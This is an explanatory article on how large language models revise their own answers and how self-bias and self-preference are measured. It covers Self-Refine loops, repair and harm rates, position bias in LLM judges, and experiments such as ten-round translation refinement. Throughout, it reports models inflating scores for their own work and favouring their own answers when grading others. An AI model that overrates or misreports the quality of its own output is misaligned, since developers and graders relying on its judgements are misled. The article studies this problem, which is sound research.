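# Self-refinement and self-bias in large language models across architectures and sizes

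## How a model revises its own output, and the kinds of model compared

Self-refinement is a way to improve a large language model's answers without training it further. A large language model is a program that writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time. In self-refinement, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it, sometimes over many rounds. This depends on the model judging its own work accurately, but many models rate their own work too highly. These errors also matter beyond self-refinement, because developers rely on the same judgement when they use models to grade other models or train a model on its own assessments.

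### One round of the loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave the loop the form that much later work starts from. In one of its examples, the request, x, is for a function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to N. A model in the role of generator, G, writes a draft, y0 = G(x), that works but is slow because it steps through the numbers and keeps a running total. A critic, C, takes the request and the draft and writes feedback, f = C(x, y0), explaining that stepping through every number is brute force and that the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the same answer at once. A refiner, R, takes the request, the draft and the feedback and returns a revision, y1 = R(x, y0, f), a one-line function that uses the formula.

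Here one model plays all three roles, with a different prompt for each, and receives no outside information, so the refinement is unguided. Refinement is guided when the feedback comes from a person, a test run, a reference answer or another model. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) give the three roles to models of different sizes, which lets them test which role most needs a capable model. The symbols above come from their paper, *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*.

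The loop also needs a rule for choosing between the draft and the revision. Madaan and colleagues mostly return the last round's output. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) replace the previous version only if the model itself scores the revision higher. This protects a good draft from a bad rewrite if the scores are right. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) assumes the scores are often wrong. Its method estimates how often the checker passes bad answers and fails good ones, separately from how often the reviser repairs or damages an answer. When there isn't enough data to tell whether the checker beats chance, the method falls back on keeping the best answer so far.

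The loop usually ends after a fixed number of rounds. Madaan and colleagues allow up to four, and Xu and colleagues run ten. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) argues that a fixed limit wastes money on easy questions and may end the loop too soon on hard ones. It proposes stopping once the meaning of the answer has barely changed for several rounds, though an answer can stabilize while still being wrong. *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026) again relies partly on the model's opinion of itself. It stops the loop when the model's critique is the single word "CONFIRMED" or its stated confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise at a maximum number of generations.

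Stopping early makes economic sense because later rounds of revision tend to add less. In Madaan and colleagues' code-optimisation task, the average score across three models rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, then only to 27.9 in the second and 28.8 in the third. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains in three models, while cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. In that paper, a constant stopping threshold did better than a fixed number of rounds.

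### Where a wrong self-judgement enters

A critic model can miss faults in a draft. Yang, Harris and colleagues give a planning task in which someone leaves the Castro at 9:00 and must meet Ronald in Chinatown for 75 minutes between 9:30 and 11:30, and Nancy on Nob Hill for 30 minutes between 11:15 and 12:00. The draft schedules Ronald for 9:30–10:30 and Nancy for 10:50–11:20, so Ronald gets only an hour and Nancy's meeting starts 25 minutes before she is free. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) caught the problem with Ronald's meeting but missed the one with Nancy's, while a critic with 32 billion caught both.

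Suppose the refiner follows the small critic, extends Ronald's meeting to 10:45 and keeps the twenty-minute gap for travel. Nancy's meeting now starts at 11:05, which is still too early. The benchmark gives zero to any plan that breaks a constraint, so the true score is still zero. But a critic that missed the second fault would find no errors, and the model would rate the revised plan higher than the original.

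A model can miss most of its own errors. On school-level maths problems, Madaan and colleagues found that ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, though its first drafts were right on only 74.8% of the problems. If both figures cover the same set, at least 19 of the roughly 25 wrong answers in every hundred received that feedback.

A critic can also report an error that doesn't exist or suggest the wrong fix for a real one. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed refinements by hand and attributed 61% to feedback that suggested an unsuitable fix, 33% to feedback that put the error in the wrong place, and only 6% to a refiner that misapplied good feedback. The refiner's share is probably low partly because their refiners were among the strongest models of 2023. Yang, Harris and colleagues observed a 0.6-billion-parameter refiner rewriting correct parts of an answer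 as it tried to apply a sound critique.

Last, the acceptance rule can let in a revision that is no better than the draft, or is worse. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 translate a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. On their scale, which runs from −25 to 0 for a flawless translation, GPT-4 and a human rater both gave the first draft −11. GPT-4 scored its first revision −10, so the rule accepted it, but the human scored it −12. The second revision described "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", which GPT-4 scored 0 and the human −11. The one-point drop in the human's score for the first revision is weak evidence because it comes from a single rater, but the 11-point gap between GPT-4 and the human on the second is hard to dismiss.

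### Self-bias and self-preference

That eleven-point gap is self-bias, the amount by which a model's score for its own output exceeds the output's true quality. Calculating it requires only one text and a trusted measure of its quality.

A model can show self-preference only when its answer is compared with another author's. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked a set of models for an easy way to clean a showerhead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended fastening a bag of vinegar around it. Two other models scored the answers, which averaged 9.25 and 9.375 out of ten, close enough for the researchers to treat them as equal. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges the pair and picks its own answer regardless of which one it reads first, the choice counts as self-preference.

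Self-bias and self-preference can occur separately. A judge that adds three points to every answer it reads shows self-bias, because it overrates its own work, but not self-preference, because it overrates all other work equally. A judge that scores its own work accurately and marks everyone else's down shows only self-preference. Choosing its own answer is not an error when that answer is better. Researchers call this legitimate self-preference, and call the preference harmful only when the judge's own answer is worse. The unguided loop is exposed mainly to self-bias, since the model compares only its own versions, while self-preference is a greater problem for leaderboards.

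### Scoring one answer, or comparing two

A judge can score each answer alone or compare two answers and choose one. Scoring an answer alone produces a number that an acceptance rule can use directly. However, Yang, Hu and colleagues describe a halo effect in which one familiar cue of style can raise the scores for accuracy, depth and clarity together, because the judge never has to compare the answer with another. Comparing two answers forces the judge to choose between them, but doesn't show whether both are poor.

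Comparing two answers also introduces position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested for this by swapping the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs, which should reverse the verdict. The verdict failed to reverse in 76.2% of cases for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Position bias is worst when the two answers are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). This complicates the work of Yang, Hu and colleagues, who use near-equal pairs to look for self-preference.

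Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show why one order is never enough. Let θ be the judge's preference for the content of answer A over answer B, and β its pull towards the first position. The log-odds that the judge picks A over B are then:

- A shown first: 2θ + 2β
- A shown second: 2θ − 2β

Adding the two lines and dividing by four gives θ, while subtracting them and dividing by four gives β. The first line alone gives only the sum θ + β, so a preference for the first slot can't be distinguished from a preference for answer A.

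Position bias can be very large. On pairs of summaries, Zhang and colleagues estimated the bias, β, at −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is indistinguishable from zero, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. In their model, ignoring ties, a β of −2.35 means that the judge picks the second of two equally good answers about 99% of the time. If an experimenter had always put Claude-Haiku-4.5's own text second, this position bias would have looked like a strong preference for its own writing.

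Careful studies ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common convention, which is to count a verdict only if it stays the same after the swap and otherwise record a tie. Yang, Hu and colleagues likewise count a self-preference only when the judge picks its own answer both times. A judge that chooses entirely by position never picks the same answer twice, so it will appear to have no self-preference even if it would favor its own answers without the position effect.

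### Grading and training on a model's own verdicts

Self-preference does the most visible damage in automated grading. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2024), for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to score conversations from its own model, DeepSeek-V3, and from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. If a judge favours its own text or text like it, the ranking depends on which model is the judge.

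Training a model on its own judgments can build in its self-bias. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3's own judgments, combined by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions where no program could check the answer. DeepSeek had first tested the model as a judge, and voting raised its accuracy on a standard benchmark from 87.0 to 89.6, but such benchmarks do not show how a model treats its own text. Xu and colleagues tested that directly by having models choose the best of their own samples as training data. LLaMA2-7B's self-bias was 8.75 points with a single sample and 20.9 when it picked from 32. The rise makes sense, because the sample a model scores highest is likely to be one it overrates.

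### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Most current language models are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces most of the feed-forward networks with sets of smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that the aim is to have more parameters with less computation.

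A small component called the router chooses which experts process each token. In DeepSeek-V3, each MoE layer has 256 routed experts and one shared expert that processes every token. The router compares the token's current representation with a vector for each routed expert and gives each expert a score between 0 and 1. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores (after a small adjustment that keeps any expert from being overloaded) and rescales their scores to add up to one. The layer then adds together the token's representation, the shared expert's output and the eight routed experts' outputs, weighted by those scores. This happens separately for each token in each MoE layer, so the experts are not like a panel of specialists discussing an answer.

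An MoE model therefore has two sizes: its total number of parameters and the number it uses for each token, called active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion, about one eighteenth, for each token (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025). The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active number largely determines how much computation each token requires. DeepSeek's two later V4 models have an even smaller active share (DeepSeek, 2026).

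| Model | Design | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | MoE | 46.7 billion | 13 billion |
| Qwen2.5 72B | dense | 72 billion | 72 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MoE | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | dense | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MoE | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MoE | 1,600 billion | 49 billion |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |

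DeepSeek-V3 has over 50% more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, but only about a tenth as many active parameters, fewer even than Qwen2.5 72B. A claim that "larger models have less self-bias" can therefore be true by one count and false by the other, so researchers who compare dense and mixture-of-experts (MoE) models have to specify which count they mean.

Neither total nor active parameter count is a reliable guide to ability. On a benchmark of competition maths, the base versions of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B scored 61.6, 54.4 and 49.0, so Llama, the larger of the two dense models, came last. The base version of V4-Flash beats that of DeepSeek-V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks, though V3.2 is larger on both counts, with the same 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters as V3. Training data and technique improve from year to year, so comparisons across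 generations reflect those improvements as well as differences in size.

### Open-weight and closed models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, count its parameters and see whether it has a router. A closed model is available only through its owner's service, and the owner doesn't have to disclose how it is built. When DeepSeek compared its chat model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it put dashes for the design and parameter counts of the other two models. Yang, Hu and colleagues classified twenty models and listed the sizes of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Grok models as "Undisclosed".

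Madaan and colleagues report that self-refinement helps consistently across model sizes, based on tests of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. But they acknowledge that the published literature does not fully describe these models, including their sizes. They can therefore rank the models only by capability, which may or may not follow size. Labels of models as open or closed also need checking. Yang, Hu and colleagues list Mistral-Nemo and GLM-4.5-Air as closed, although the weights of both are free to download.

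A difference in self-bias between a closed model and an open one could come from size, design, training data or release date, and an outsider cannot separate these causes. The effect of size is much easier to isolate within one open-weight family, whose models have broadly similar designs and training. Yang, Harris and colleagues take this approach with six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion.

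## How self-refinement and self-bias are measured

The simplest way to compare model sizes within a family is by final accuracy, the share of questions a model has right when the refinement loop ends. Users care about final accuracy, but it mostly reflects the quality of the first drafts. Subtracting the drafts' accuracy gives the change due to revision, Δ = Acc₁ − Acc₀. Δ measures only the net effect of correcting some wrong answers and changing some right answers to wrong ones.

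### Repairs and damage

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the two effects. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right. The harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. Together they determine the change in accuracy:

Δ = (1 − Acc₀) × recovery rate − Acc₀ × harm rate

Two of Zhang's runs show how much the results depend on the starting point. One model answered school-level maths problems and the other yes/no questions about a text.

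| | Llama-3.1-8B, maths | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right, then wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong, then right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong before and after | 708 | 227 |
| Initial accuracy | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model corrected the same share of its wrong answers as the smaller model and changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones. With the smaller model's rates and the same starting point, it would have lost about 13 points. A finding that refinement helps small models more than large ones may therefore reflect only the small models' lower starting accuracy.

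Setting Δ to zero gives the break-even point. With recovery rate r and harm rate h, revision raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy is below r/(r + h), which is 86.5% for the 70-billion-parameter run. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the same reasoning to repeated rounds on a single question. If P is the probability of a right answer after round t, then:

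P(t) = (1 − h) × P(t−1) + r × (1 − P(t−1))

If r and h stay constant, P converges to the break-even point, r/(r + h), whether it starts above or below it. The paper treats the rates as constant because the model sees only its latest answer in each round. The rates for a whole benchmark will still drift, because the model fixes the easy errors first and the hard ones remain.

The split itself is older. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, call the recovery rate the critique score, and call one minus the harm rate the confidence level. They also propose a single score that adjusts for initial accuracy:

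RSS = (Acc₁ − Acc₀²) / (2Acc₀ − 2Acc₀²)

A score of 0.5 means no change in accuracy. A score of 0 means the model keeps right answers only as often as a fresh attempt would be right, and corrects no wrong ones. A score of 1 means it keeps every right answer and corrects wrong ones as often as a fresh attempt would be right. On school-level maths, Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, a score of 0.67, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, a score of 0.37.

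The adjustment can produce scores above the supposed maximum. Zhang's Llama-3.1-8B run would score 1.39, because the model repaired 35% of its errors after getting only 17.4% of the questions right at first. The 17.4% looks suspiciously low, since an earlier Llama of the same size scored 71.0% on the same benchmark. The prompt, the length limit or the way Zhang's program extracted answers probably lowered the first score, and some of the repairs may only have undone that effect.

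The recovery rate has other problems. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which resist correction. If so, comparing the recovery rates of a small model and a large one means comparing easy mistakes with hard ones. The recovery rate also depends on the number of possible answers. On a yes/no question, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so the recovery rate is how often the model switches when it is wrong. A model that switched at random on a fifth of the questions would have recovery and harm rates of 20% each, and would gain accuracy whenever it started below 50%.

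Small denominators also add noise. The 8-billion-parameter model started with only 230 right answers, so the 95% interval around its 19.1% harm rate runs from 14.2% to 24.3%.

None of these rates shows which role in the loop failed. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) therefore measures the critic separately, by its recall (how often it rejects a wrong draft) and its false-rejection rate (how often it rejects a right one). Neither figure means much without the other, because a critic that rejects everything has perfect recall. The paper then sorts the rejections by whether the revision repaired the answer, damaged it, left it unchanged or replaced one wrong answer with another. The last two outcomes don't change accuracy. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* adds locating the error as a step between detecting and correcting it.

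### A model's scores for its own work

To measure self-bias, researchers also need the model's own scores. Xu and colleagues average the gap between the score a model is expected to give each of its outputs, ŝ, and that output's true quality, q:

Bias = (1/n) × Σ (ŝᵢ − qᵢ)

GPT-4's scores for its three translations of the Yoruba sentence about diabetic mice were 0, 2 and 11 points too high, so its mean bias on them was 4.33.

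When an answer can only be right or wrong, and the model can only pass or fail it, the mean bias is the model's pass rate minus its accuracy. It splits in the same way as Zhang's Δ:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × share of wrong answers passed − Acc × share of right answers failed

Bias measured as approval rate minus accuracy is a poor basis for comparing models of different sizes, since it can fall simply because larger models have fewer wrong answers to approve. A model that approves everything it writes has a bias of 1 − Acc, which is 0.5 if half its answers are right but only 0.05 if 95% are. ChatGPT's 94% approval rate and 74.8% accuracy on maths, if they cover the same questions, give a bias of about 0.19, close to the maximum of 0.25 possible at that accuracy. Graded scales have the same problem. On the translation scale from −25 to 0, a model can overrate a text worth −22 by up to 22 points,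 but a text worth −3 by only 3. The share of wrong answers that a model approves is a fairer basis for comparison, but few studies report it.

A mean can also hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose a model underrates four of its answers by one point each and overrates a fifth by four. Its mean bias is zero, but a loop that keeps the highest-scoring version will tend to keep the fifth. Xu and colleagues therefore add distance skewness, which measures how lopsided the scoring errors, x, are around zero:

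dSkew = 1 − Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ |xᵢ + xⱼ|

Both sums run over every ordered pair of errors, including each error paired with itself. For errors of 0, 2 and 11, the differences add up to 44 and the sums to 78, so the skewness is 1 − 44/78 = 0.44. Leaving out the self-pairs would lower it to 0.15, but doing so has little effect when there are hundreds of outputs. The five errors in the invented case have a skewness of 0.375 even though their mean is zero.

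Skewness is 0 when the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 when they are all the same nonzero number. It doesn't measure the direction or size of the errors, so it is useful only alongside the mean. For example, a model that underrates every answer by ten points and one that overrates every answer by a tenth of a point both have a skewness of 1.

Neither number separates a model's favouritism towards its own text from general leniency. Separating them would require the model's scores for other authors' texts. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version also pushes the measured bias above zero, even if the scoring errors are random and average zero.

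### Choosing between its own answer and another's

In the pairwise test in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) show a judge its own answer and another model's, without names, and let it pick one or declare a tie. The judge sees each pair in both orders. If it picks an answer in one order and declares a tie in the other, the pick stands, but two conflicting picks count as a tie. Yang, Hu and colleagues use a stricter rule that requires a self-pick in both orders, so Chen, Wei and colleagues' rule would tend to give higher self-preference figures for the same judge.

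In this example, a judge compares its own answer with an opponent's on ten questions, and exactly one of the two answers is right each time. The judge's answer is right on six questions, and it picks its own answer on five of those. It also picks its own answer on three of the four where the opponent is right. When there are several opponents, Chen, Wei and colleagues average their three measures over them. For the single opponent here, the measures are as follows.

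| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference ratio | self-picks ÷ all comparisons | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Legitimate ratio | self-picks that are right ÷ all self-picks | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Harmful propensity | self-picks when only the other answer is right ÷ all such questions | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The self-preference ratio rises both when a model favours its own answers and when its answers are better. If a model is right on six of ten questions, a perfect judge would pick its answer six times, so a ratio of 0.80 suggests favouritism. The same ratio would be too low for a model that was right on nine.

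The legitimate ratio depends heavily on how well the judge answers questions, not just on how fairly it compares answers. In this example, a judge that always picked its own answer would have a legitimate ratio of 0.60. If its answers were right on 95% of the questions, the ratio would be 0.95, even though the judge had compared nothing. Harmful propensity avoids this problem by counting only the questions on which the judge's answer was worse.

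Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, combine the two sides. They define bias as the average probability that the judge picks itself, SP, minus how often its answer is really the better one, Acc. They then split the result:

Bias = SP − Acc = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

ILSP, short for illegitimate self-preference, is the harmful propensity calculated from the judge's probabilities instead of its final verdicts. LSP is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better. In the example LSP is 5/6, which is easy to confuse with the legitimate ratio of 5/8. LSP divides by the questions the judge should have won, and the legitimate ratio divides by the times it picked itself. Treating each pick as a probability of one, the calculation is:

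Bias = 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.167 = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

The first term measures undeserved credit the judge gave itself, and the second measures merit it failed to recognise. Because the second term is subtracted from the first, a judge can make many mistakes in both directions and still have a bias of zero.

Measured bias also depends on the opponent's strength. A judge that flips a coin has ILSP and LSP of 0.5 each, so its bias is 0.5 − Acc. It appears to favour itself by 40 points if its own answers win 10% of the time, and to undervalue itself by 40 points if they win 90% of the time. An experiment that pits small and large judges against the same strong opponent can therefore show bias falling with size only because the larger judges' answers are better more often.

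Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use nearly the same subtraction for open-ended questions, with three other models supplying the correct verdicts. They call the result the DBG score. Their derivation shows another weakness. Let δ be how much better the judge's answer is, b its bias towards that answer, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Then:

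DBG = average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

The same underlying bias produces different scores against different opponents. With b = 1, the score is 0.23 when the two answers are equally good, but only 0.03 when the judge's answer is better by δ = 3, because bias can do little to help an answer that would win anyway.

### A control for hard questions

Harmful propensity counts only the questions on which the judge gave the worse answer, and these are usually the ones it finds hard. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it, and oracle labels can't correct for this.

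Roytburg and colleagues test for this by replacing the judge's losing answer with a losing answer from another model, K. The opposing answer, from a reference model R, stays the same:

Residual self-preference = average of [P(judge picks its own answer over R's) − P(judge picks K's answer over R's)]

The average covers questions on which the judge's answer and K's are both worse than R's. In the worked example, the judge picked its own losing answer on three of four questions. If it also picks K's losing answer on three of those four, the residual is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. The harmful propensity is still 0.75 and the bias still 0.20, but the judge is bad at these questions and shows no sign of favouring itself. If it picked K's answer only once, the residual would be 0.50. Roytburg and colleagues average the probabilities over both orders and every available substitute, and use a paired t-test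 to check whether the mean is above zero.

The control's quality depends on how closely the two losing answers match, but the only requirement is that both lost. K's answer could be far worse than the judge's, or wrong for a different reason. For example, if the judge gets 12 as the answer to a maths problem, and its own solution gives 12 while K's gives 15, it may pick its own because the answer matches. That would be a mistake about maths more than a preference for its own writing.

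Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer, and separately by using only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. They report that the findings hold, but for four of the eleven judges, the sign of the residual depends on which of the three matching rules they used. All the estimates for those four are below 0.07 in size, so the choice of rule mostly affects whether a small effect appears. For Llama-3.3-70B, though, the residual ranges from 0.02 to 0.13 across the rules. Excluding substitutes from the judge's own family made little difference.

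Strong judges are also harder to test, because they fail less often. On one set of competition maths problems, Roytburg and colleagues had 144 usable failures for Llama-3.2-3B and only 20 for Qwen2.5-72B.

### Answers of nearly equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues avoid the question of who deserved to win by comparing answers of about the same quality. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro each score every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. The researchers average the two scores and treat answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. They then calculate:

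Residual self-preference = (rate of picking itself in both orders) − (rate of picking a designated third-party answer in both orders)

For the second rate, the judge compares answers from two other models, both about as good as its own. The researchers designate one of the two in advance as the target. If a judge picks itself in both orders on 55% of its own pairs and picks the target in both orders on 40% of third-party pairs, its residual is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15.

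As Yang, Hu and colleagues define it, the subtraction does little to remove a judge's general tastes in style or length, though they intend it to remove both these and position effects. The formula includes each third-party pair twice, once with each answer as the target. A judge that picks the same answer in both orders scores one out of two on that pair, whichever answer that is, and a judge whose pick changes with the order scores zero. The baseline is therefore half the rate at which the judge gives consistent verdicts. The 40% in the example means only that the judge was consistent on 80% of third-party pairs.

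Suppose a judge prefers long answers and also writes them. On third-party pairs it consistently picks the longer answer, so its baseline is 0.50. On its own pairs it picks itself 90% of the time, because its answer is usually longer. The residual is 0.40, even though the judge would have treated the same text the same way if another model had written it. Roytburg and colleagues' control handles this case better because it puts another model's answer in the same comparison, but it matches answers by outcome, not style, so some of the length effect can remain.

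The subtraction used by Yang, Hu and colleagues also can't detect a self-preference that position bias hides. They partly guard against this with a separate test, where each judge compares 100 pairs of answers whose scores differ by at least 2.5 points. They count a judge as unreliable if it picks the better answer less than 80% of the time, whatever its residual.

The threshold of 0.25 points is also optimistic, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer. If their errors were independent and averaged zero, the mean of the two scores would typically be off by half that gap, about 0.27 points, which is more than the threshold. Some pairs counted as equal must therefore be unequal. The researchers varied the threshold from 0 to 0.75 points and found that the direction of bias stayed the same for the most self-favouring and the most self-critical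 judge. They did not report this check for the eighteen judges in between, for whom a small error could change the sign of the measured bias.

### Where the true labels come from

Every measure of bias here compares a model's verdict with an oracle label, so an error in the label can look like a bias in the model.

Answer keys and program tests are the most reliable measures because they don't favour a style of writing. Most of their errors come from the steps around them. Zhang's program, for example, has to extract a final answer from the model's text, and it marks the answer wrong if it finds none. The rules for applying a revision also affect the results. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision, with none repaired or damaged. This partly reflects the protocol, which kept 432 of the model's 1,319 drafts by default, while the model explicitly voted to keep another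 869. Phi-4-reasoning-plus ran out of reasoning tokens on 650 first attempts and 546 revisions, so its 27 repaired and 31 damaged answers may reflect where the reasoning stopped as much as the model's judgement.

The oracle and the critic can also apply different standards. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, a model has to use about thirty given words in a short text, and a program checks for exact matches. One GPT-4 text used "removing" and "serving" where the list had "remove" and "serve", so it failed on both words. The generator was told to match the words exactly, but the critic was asked only which concepts were missing. A critic that sensibly accepted "removing" would therefore appear biased.

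Errors in the answer key would distort measurements of strong models most. Suppose five answers in a 500-question key are wrong, and a model solves all but 20 of the questions. Its apparent failures would then include up to five correct answers, a fifth of the total, and its measured harmful propensity would rise each time the judge rightly preferred one of them. For a weak model with 250 real failures, the same five errors would hardly matter.

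Human raters can judge open-ended work that has no answer key, but they are expensive and disagree with one another. Yang, Hu and colleagues estimate that having three people label each of their 2,000 answers would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, compared with $77.81 for the two scoring models. When three experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cost also keeps samples small. Xu and colleagues checked self-bias by having one graduate student mark 50 translations per model from the start and the end of the refinement loop.

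For the rest of their translations, Xu and colleagues used BLEURT, a program that scores a translation by its similarity to a human one. BLEURT's scores run from about 0 to 1, so they converted them to the human scale by matching percentiles in 28,125 translations that had both kinds of score. This preserves BLEURT's ranking, but the converted scores are at the right level only if the new translations resemble those 28,125. If every converted score were five points too low, every model's mean bias would be five points too high. Such an error would affect differences between models or between rounds much less than the absolute figures.

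For open-ended work, other language models are the cheapest oracles but also the hardest to trust. Yang, Hu and colleagues' two scoring models ranked answers with a correlation of 0.658. On pairs of answers deliberately chosen to be close, their verdicts on whether the two were equal matched the experts' 79.8% of the time. Roytburg and colleagues report chance-corrected agreement of 0.60 to 0.68 between pairs of the three models they used as oracles. Each model agreed more with the majority verdict, at 0.77 to 0.84, but its own vote counted towards that majority. None of these figures would reveal a preference shared by the oracles, such as one for long answers. Both Chen, Wang and colleagues and Yang, Hu and colleagues at least choose oracles from outside the model families they test.

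Chen, Wang and colleagues checked their three-model oracle against human judgments on 100 questions. The oracle chose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answer over Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 66% of the time, and people chose it 63% of the time, but the two sets of labels matched on only 74% of the questions.

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model had judged these pairs and always agreed with the people. Measured against the oracle, its bias would be 0.63 − 0.66 = −0.03, close to the correct value of zero. But the oracle preferred the smaller model's answer on 34 questions, and the totals imply that people disagreed on 11 or 12 of those. The judge would have picked its own answer on each of them, so its measured harmful propensity would be about a third, even though none of its choices were harmful by the human standard. Some of the 26 disagreements are presumably the people's mistakes, but on open-ended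 tasks a model oracle can be accurate enough to measure overall bias and still far too noisy to measure harmful propensity.

Roytburg and colleagues' control should remove much of this error, since the oracle will also mislabel some of the substitutes' answers. It won't remove errors that mainly affect the judge's own answers, as would happen if the oracle underrated a style that the judge both uses and prefers.

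## Experiments that repeat the loop and check the model's scores

To test whether self-bias grows as a model revises, researchers can repeat the loop many times and compare the model's score with an outside measure after each round. Xu and colleagues concluded that it does grow, based on a widely cited experiment with six models that are now old. Three were closed (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini) and three were open-weight (LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B). The models did overrate their own work, often badly. The growth is harder to interpret, because the loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher, and that rule inflates scores even when the scorer isn't biased toward its own work.

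### Ten rounds of translation

The main task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, with 100 sentences per language. After each draft, the model listed the errors it found, with the location, type and severity of each. Each minor error took one point off the score and each major error took off five, to a minimum of −25. The model then rewrote the translation using this list. When listing errors, it had access to the current version but nothing from earlier rounds.

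On average across the four languages, every model overrated its own translations, and the overrating increased over the rounds. The three open-weight models and GPT-3.5-Turbo showed more self-bias than GPT-4 and Gemini. The scores GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations rose, but quality as measured by the automatic metric BLEURT did not improve.

A graduate student then marked 50 Yoruba translations by each closed model at the start and end of the loop. The last column below, calculated from the two scores, gives the share of the student's deductions that the model did not make.

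| Model | Round | Human score | Own score | Self-bias | Deductions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | −15.0 | −6.92 | 8.06 | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | −15.1 | −0.52 | 14.6 | 97% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0 | −22.2 | −2.61 | 19.6 | 88% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10 | −21.9 | −0.03 | 21.9 | 100% |
| Gemini | 0 | −17.3 | −8.92 | 9.62 | 48% |
| Gemini | 10 | −18.3 | −0.72 | 17.6 | 96% |

(Gemini's two starting scores differ by 8.38, not by the 9.62 that the paper reports, so one of the three figures is wrong.)

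By round ten, all three models gave their translations almost perfect scores, so self-bias at that point mostly measures how bad the translations were. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the most because its translations were the worst, and GPT-4 had the least because its translations were the best. At the start, GPT-4 and Gemini caught about half of what the student caught and GPT-3.5-Turbo caught an eighth, but ten rounds of revision almost erased that difference.

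Access is a poor explanation for the gap between closed and open-weight models, since GPT-3.5-Turbo is closed but behaved like the open-weight models. Capability is a better explanation. Size may matter too, since the open-weight models were all small or medium-sized, but the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of capability.

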